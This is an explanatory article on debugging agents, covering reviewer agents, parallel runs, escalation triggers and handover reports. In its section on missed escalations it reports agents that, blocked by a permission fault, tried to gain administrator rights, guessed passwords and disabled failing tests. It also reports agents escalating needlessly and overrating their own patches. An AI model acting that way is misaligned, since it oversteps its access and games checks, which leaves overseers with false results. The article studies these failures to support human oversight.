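In September 2025, Liu and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could correct the flawed reasoning they had found in failed runs. They added a second agent, the Expert, to OpenHands. It acts as a senior technical lead and checks the work of the Executor, which investigates and repairs the bug as usual. Both agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the reviewer was not a stronger model.

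The Executor had to consult the Expert after exploring the code, before writing a fix and whenever it got stuck. The Expert also reviewed the session every 25 rounds. Because a run could last only 40 rounds, this review could happen at most once.

The researchers ran the pair on 108 issues from their hand-labelled sample that OpenHands had failed to solve. The pair solved 24 (22.2%). A single OpenHands agent with Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer model, solved seven.

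One of the 24 was django-11239, a request to support encrypted connections in the Django command that opens a database shell. The Executor planned to pass the encryption settings to PostgreSQL's client as command-line arguments. The Expert explained that the client expects environment variables, and the Executor changed its plan before writing any code. The Executor had lacked a fact and was not ignoring evidence. In six of the other solved cases, which were closer to fixation, the Expert corrected a misreading of the output from a script that reproduced the bug.

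Liu and colleagues did not rerun the original agent as a control. They took its failures from published leaderboard runs, then gave the Expert-Executor pair a new attempt at those issues. Agents sometimes solve a task on a second attempt, so a rerun without a reviewer would probably have solved some of those issues too.

The correlations reported by Srinivasan and colleagues allow a rough estimate. If μ is an agent's overall solve rate and ρ is the intraclass correlation, then:

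P(success on the second attempt | failure on the first) = μ × (1 − ρ)

OpenHands solved 53% of the benchmark. With correlations of 0.71 to 0.82, a second attempt would succeed on 10% to 15% of the 108 failed issues, or about 11 to 16. By this estimate, roughly half to two-thirds of the 24 solutions could have come from trying again. The estimate is uncertain because the correlations come from other models and tasks.

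The result for Claude 4 Sonnet seems to favor the reviewer, since a newer model would normally do at least as well as a rerun of the older one, but the comparison of 24 with seven may exaggerate the reviewer's value. Seven is surprisingly low. Even if the newer agent had solved every task that the original agent solved, a rate of seven in 108 on the rest would give it only about 56% on the full benchmark. Gao and Peng's agent solved 75 of 100 tasks from the same benchmark with the same model. They used a different harness, but the gap is large enough to suggest that something in the setup held back the single agent.

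The Expert also had a list of common failure types that the researchers had drawn up partly from the same failed runs. The list contained no solutions, but it may have fit these issues better than it would fit new ones. The reviewer's calls also used extra compute that the original agent did not have.

A reviewer can also make a good agent worse. Wang and colleagues tested SWE-PRM, which sends an agent regular feedback, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reviewer. It raised the solve rate of Qwen3.5-9B from 48.2% to 52.4% but lowered that of the stronger Qwen3.6-27B from 66.6% to 63.4%. The researchers suggest the feedback interrupted sound reasoning. Testing a reviewer only on known failures would miss this harm, so the tests also need runs that would have succeeded without it.

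### Parallel runs

An agent can explore different causes by making several separate attempts, as long as it doesn't make the same mistake in all of them. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, eight attempts have a 94% chance of at least one success. But if the agent always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, eight attempts still solve only 30%. Debugging agents are closer to the second case because their attempts are highly correlated.

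Different tools may provide more variety. Liu and colleagues compared three tools running the same model on the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Between them, the tools solved 335 tasks, while the best one alone solved 265. Some of the difference would come from simply making three attempts, and the researchers did not run one tool three times for comparison.

Running an agent several times also requires a way to choose between the results. Xia and colleagues ran each research question eight times and took the most common answer. Removing the runs that had given up or expressed uncertainty before taking the vote raised accuracy from 64.9% to 69.4% for Qwen3.5, and from 64.0% to 66.6% for GLM-4.7. This filter would not remove a confident misdiagnosis. Voting is also harder with patches, because two correct fixes can contain different code.

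Kim and colleagues avoided that problem by looking for agreement among models on where to work. They ran six models besides GPT-5 on each SWE-bench Verified task and noted which files at least three of them had opened. When GPT-5 opened one of those files, the harness added a message that the file was relevant. GPT-5 solved 345 of 500 tasks with these messages, up from 330. It gained 39 tasks and lost 24, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). The developers had changed only about half of the files chosen this way, so the message sometimes made GPT-5 more confident in the wrong file. The method also needed six extra runs per task.

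Xia and colleagues compared parallel runs with trimmed context more fairly by giving both about the same number of tool calls. Parallel runs with full histories matched or beat the best trimming method on the benchmark where agents seldom gave up, but did worse than it on the other two. The better method may therefore depend on how the agents usually fail.

### Testing the methods fairly

A fair test would start from runs in which an agent kept its diagnosis despite seeing evidence against it. Researchers could save each run at that point and try each method several times from there, including simply continuing and starting fresh. Every version would have the same remaining budget, which would also have to cover any reviewer or parallel runs. The fresh start would show how much of any gain comes from simply trying again.

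The test should record whether the agent changed its diagnosis, since a patch can pass by luck or fail because of a coding error. It should also include runs in which the agent's diagnosis is already correct, to measure how often each method makes the agent abandon it.

Such a test would need many runs. Jain and Vedam had five attempts for each combination of task and model, and used a strict statistical test to compare restarting with continuing at several points in the run. The data were too sparse to settle any of the 103 comparisons they could make.

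## When should an agent hand the problem to a person?

An agent should hand a problem to a person when the downsides of another attempt probably outweigh the benefits. The downsides include any damage from a wrong fix, so an agent should usually hand over sooner on a live service than in a test repository. In experiments, agents often kept going long after they had enough evidence to stop, and models were poor at predicting which runs would succeed.

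### Escalation triggers

An escalation trigger is a condition under which the agent stops and hands the problem to a person. A loop alarm or a spent budget can be a trigger, and the table lists five others. The harness can check some of these five by itself but relies on the agent's reports for the rest.

| Trigger | What the harness can observe | What depends on the agent's report |
|---|---|---|
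| Several failed fixes on one hypothesis | Edits and test results | Which hypothesis each edit was meant to test |
| No available test can separate the remaining hypotheses | Which tests have run, and their results | The hypotheses and what each one predicts |
| Missing access or information | Permission errors, refused logins, failed installations | A gap in the requirements |
| The next action is hard to undo | The command, its target and whether a backup exists | The likely effects of an unfamiliar script |
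| Low confidence | Indirect signs, such as disagreement between runs | The estimate itself |

When a fix fails, the agent should test a different hypothesis, and hand the problem to a person once it has no good alternatives left.

An agent should ask a person for help when two hypotheses fit every result it can get, unless one harmless fix would cover both causes. Suppose a service drops connections only under heavy traffic, and either the server or the client software could be at fault. An agent that can't see the live traffic may never find out which, but a person with access might find out in minutes.

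Agents commonly stop because they lack access or because a requirement was never written down. Missing access usually produces an error message, but an unwritten requirement does not. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that when the company's coding agent, Claude Code, stopped by itself, it was requesting credentials or access in 12% of cases and clarifying a vague or incomplete request in 13%.

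An agent that asks a person only before irreversible actions would rarely interrupt anyone, since Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API were irreversible. By default, Claude Code asks before it runs a command or changes a file, which is much more disruptive, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* warns that people eventually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

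### Weighing the costs

If the agent hands over now, the cost is H, the value of the time a person will need to fix the bug. If it makes another attempt first, the expected cost is:

c + wD + (1 − p)H

Here c is the cost of the attempt in computing and delay, and p is the chance that it fixes the bug. The chance that the agent applies a wrong fix that does damage is w, and D is the cost of that damage. The agent should hand over if this total is more than H, which simplifies to:

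c + wD > pH

The left side is the expected cost of another attempt, and the right side is the expected value of the person's time that the attempt would save. The rule assumes that the person can fix the bug without causing further damage, and that a later handover would take no more of their time than one now.

All the figures in this example are assumptions. As in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, three failed patches have cut an agent's confidence in its diagnosis from 70% to about 24%, so the next patch has about a 13% chance of working. Another attempt costs $2, while a person's time would cost $60. The agent also has a 10% chance of applying a harmful fix, which would cost $20 to undo in a test repository and $5,000 on a live service.

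| Setting | Expected saving (pH) | Expected cost (c + wD) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test repository | $8 | $4 | Try again |
| Live service | $8 | $502 | Hand over |

In the test repository, the agent should hand over after the fifth failure, when the expected saving falls to about $3. On the live service, it should have handed over before the first patch, when the expected saving was only about $21. During an outage, c and H would also include the losses incurred while the agent or the person works.

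The harness could instead let the agent work on a copy of the live service and ask for approval only before it deploys a fix. This reduces the risk, but the reviewer has to be very reliable. If the reviewer approves one in ten harmful fixes, the expected damage is still $50, which is more than another attempt would save.

In practice, p and w are hard to estimate. A team could use its own records of how often agents fix similar bugs and how often someone has to reverse a fix. The agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute, as the studies below show.

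### Missed escalations

Chen and colleagues tested whether agents stop when they can't continue without help. They took repair tasks that agents could normally attempt and added faults to the environment, such as source files the agent could not change. For each fault, they defined the evidence an agent needed to know that only outside help would work.

In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in a folder that only the administrator could change. By step 5, it had failed to make the edit, checked who owned the folder and failed to change the permissions. It then kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights and disabled the failing test. It stopped only when its budget ran out.

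This was common across the eight models in the study. Agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of the runs that needed outside help, after seven or eight steps on average. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs reached a framework limit, usually the cap of 80 steps. The agents could have ended the run earlier and reported that they had not verified their work.

Once the agents had a tool for contacting a person and instructions on when to use it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. Unsafe requests made after the agent had enough evidence, such as attempts to guess passwords or disable tests, fell from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. Failing to escalate can therefore cause damage as well as waste money.

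Some models rarely used the tool. Qwen3-Coder-30B contacted a person in only 19.7% of the runs that needed help. For this model, the researchers added a monitor that watched for certain combinations of errors and reminded the agent to review what work was still possible. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the share of blocked runs in which the agent asked for help from 16.3% to 42.5%. When a script then removed the fault, the share of tasks solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The monitor did not significantly change results on tasks without a fault.

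These faults leave clear error messages, so the study tests the missing-access trigger better than the others. An agent with a wrong diagnosis may have no comparable evidence that it needs help.

### Needless escalations

A tool for contacting a person can also make agents give up too soon. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, some faults were temporary and cleared after two failed calls. In ten runs with these faults, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent asked for help without writing any code. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% when it had the tool.

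Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured together the questions agents failed to ask and the ones they asked needlessly. They removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated person, who supplied the information if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied "irrelevant question".

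The table gives the share of gaps the agent never resolved by asking and the share of its questions that were irrelevant, both calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Programming: gaps missed | Programming: irrelevant questions | Databases: gaps missed | Databases: irrelevant questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.5% | 43.5% | 86.0% | 44.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.0% | 47.7% | 77.3% | 45.7% |
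| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.8% | 52.5% | 40.8% | 64.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 73.7% | 38.8% | 45.7% |

On the programming tasks, every model missed most of the information gaps, and in most cases about half or more of the questions were irrelevant. The models solved 67% to 85% of these tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information from the start, but 1% to 9% when they had to ask for it. The researchers built the tasks so that an agent needed every missing piece, which makes the drop larger than it would be in most ordinary work. Some of the questions counted as irrelevant may have been sensible ones about something other than the planned gaps.

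Asking all the questions at the start would not solve the problem. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% from the task description alone. Training may help more. A model with 32 billion parameters asked better questions and solved more tasks after it was trained with rewards for relevant questions that covered the gaps.

A second agent can handle routine problems before they reach a person. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents that translated six programs escalated 125 problems. Another agent dealt with 96, mostly common ones such as temporary errors and mismatched output formats. The other 29 reached the user and took about five minutes each, or almost two and a half hours in total. At the same rate, all 125 would have taken more than ten hours.

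### Confidence as a trigger

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had a separate copy of a coding agent's model predict whether the agent would succeed on each of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The copy could read the code and the patch but not run the tests.

The table shows how well the models judged finished patches. The ranking score is the chance that a randomly chosen successful patch received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

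| Model | Actual success | Average prediction | Ranking score | Ranking score when told to look for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Lowering every estimate could correct for overconfidence, but it would not make the estimates better at ranking successful runs above failed ones. Without a good ranking, an escalation trigger hands over successful runs about as often as failed ones. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic, but the gains in ranking for Gemini and Claude were small enough to be due to chance.

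Doubts during a run were no more useful. Opus 4.5's average confidence estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, and it fell slightly further in successful runs than in failed ones. A harness that handed the problem to a person when confidence dropped would have interrupted many runs that were going well.

Records of past work may be a better basis for an estimate. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) describes a method that uses a store of earlier experience after a run is finished. On SWE-bench Verified, its ranking scores were 0.775 to 0.846 across four models, compared with 0.595 to 0.806 for a model trained to judge patches. The method could help a team decide which patches a person should review, but the study did not test when to stop an agent partway through a run. The tasks also differed from those in Kaddour and colleagues' study, so the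 scores are not directly comparable.

### How often users step in

In real use, people often correct agents without being asked. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of coding sessions, found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and pushed back on a finished response after about 46% of prompts. Counting only interruptions would therefore make agents seem to need much less correction than they do.

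Anthropic found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let it act without approving each step, so they seem to watch for problems instead of checking every action. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much. Some of these interruptions probably happened when the agent should have asked for help, but users also interrupt because they have changed their minds or want to do the next step themselves.

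In *SWE-chat*, users interrupted the agent more often than it stopped to ask them a question. Anthropic found the reverse for Claude Code on complex tasks, but did not measure whether the questions were necessary.

Developers' preferences about when an agent should check in vary with their experience of agents going wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey in which 63% of the developers who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money wanted it to check in when it used more than expected. A fixed trigger would therefore suit some users better than others.

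### What a handover should contain

A useful handover lets the person continue without repeating the agent's work or having to accept its diagnosis. It should contain:

- **Observations:** the original report, error messages, test results and relevant log lines, with the commands that produced them.
- **Current state:** the edits still in the code, and which of them the agent has tested.
- **Failed attempts:** each fix, the hypothesis behind it and the result.
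- **Interpretation:** the agent's leading explanation, with the evidence for and against it.
- **Untested hypotheses:** other possible causes, and a test that could rule each one out.
- **Request:** why the agent stopped, what it needs and when it could resume.

In ZooKeeper-3769, for example, the crash in server 1's log was an observation, and the developer's idea that server 3 had sent an incomplete message was at first an untested hypothesis. But separating observations from hypotheses is not enough if the agent has missed the important observation, as it did in the failed attempt at that bug. A handover should include the full logs and the searches the agent ran, so the person can see where it didn't look.

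When agents ask for help, they often leave out some of what they have already done. Chen and colleagues used a language model to rate 3,149 requests for help, and it rated 74.1% of them sufficient for a person to act on. Almost all the requests fully described the obstacle, but 35.7% gave an incomplete account of what the agent had changed and tested. The harness could add much of the missing information from its own records.

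Some evidence supports combining the two sources. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) found that handover reports were more useful when they combined the outgoing worker's account with system records. Comparing the sources in a structured way also produced much less misinformation than asking a language model to write the report directly. The study estimated the quality of the reports but did not have anyone resume the task from them.

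In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) tested handoffs to another agent rather than to a person. They interrupted agents on 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and gave new agents the unfinished code, alone or with a record of the earlier work. When both agents used Qwen3.6-27B, the successor's run had a median of 99 recorded actions and results with the code alone and 55 with structured notes. It solved 46.4% of the cases without notes and 50.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The notes clearly saved work, but some successors may have trusted them too much. When Gemma took over unfinished repairs, it solved slightly fewer with notes than without them.

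### Passing on a wrong diagnosis

A handover may anchor the person on the agent's mistake. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by comparing programmers who receive a debugging agent's handover with a wrong diagnosis to programmers who receive only the observations, but related experiments suggest that the risk is real.

The closest study is *Automatically Generated Patches as Debugging Aids* (2014), in which 95 people tried to fix five real bugs. For each bug, they received a good patch, a poor patch or just the name of the faulty method. Good patches led to more correct fixes, but people who received poor patches did worse than those who received only the method name. The patches came from older repair programs with no written explanation, so a persuasive one from a language model could have a larger or smaller effect.

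Giving developers a correct patch among wrong ones doesn't always help them fix a bug. In *Characterizing Developer Use of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019), Cambronero, Shen and colleagues told two groups of developers which line of a program was faulty. One group also received five possible patches, one of them correct, but produced no more correct fixes than the other group.

In Alaboudi and LaToza's experiment, giving developers hypotheses helped them, perhaps because each hypothesis came with instructions for testing it. But every list of hypotheses included the right one, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the agent's only hypothesis is wrong.

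Doctors can also follow bad advice from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced radiologists' fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Training may not be enough to prevent this. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower than those whose advice had none.

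The format of the advice may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave radiologists diagnoses from GPT-4 in different forms. When the leading diagnosis was wrong, radiologists chose it in 63% to 80% of cases if it headed a ranked list of five, compared with 25% to 31% if they saw a single diagnosis and 30% if they saw step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format, so the cases may explain part of the gap. Still, a ranked list does not necessarily encourage people to consider the alternatives. Programmers have an advantage because they can often run a test to decide between two causes.

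A harness could reduce the risk by showing the observations before the diagnosis. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system built for faults in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The system first builds a timeline from the truck's recordings. Several agents then propose causes, and each must list evidence against its own explanation or state that it found none. If the person who reported the fault suggested a cause, only one agent sees the suggestion.

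In one of the 12 test incidents, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, and in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The reporter blamed the speed control. A single agent that saw this theory based all three of its hypotheses on it. In the larger system, an agent that had not seen the theory found the real fault. A brief burst of speed had switched off the search for dangerous ground. But in another incident, only the agent that had seen the reporter's theory found the right cause, so deleting such theories could also make agents miss the right cause.

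Two Volvo engineers rated the results against the known fixes. Both found the timeline useful for narrowing the search in eight incidents, including two in which neither accepted any of the proposed causes. They disagreed in five incidents about whether the system had found the right cause. A person who is handed an unsolved bug has no known fix to compare the diagnosis with, and may find a wrong one even harder to recognise.
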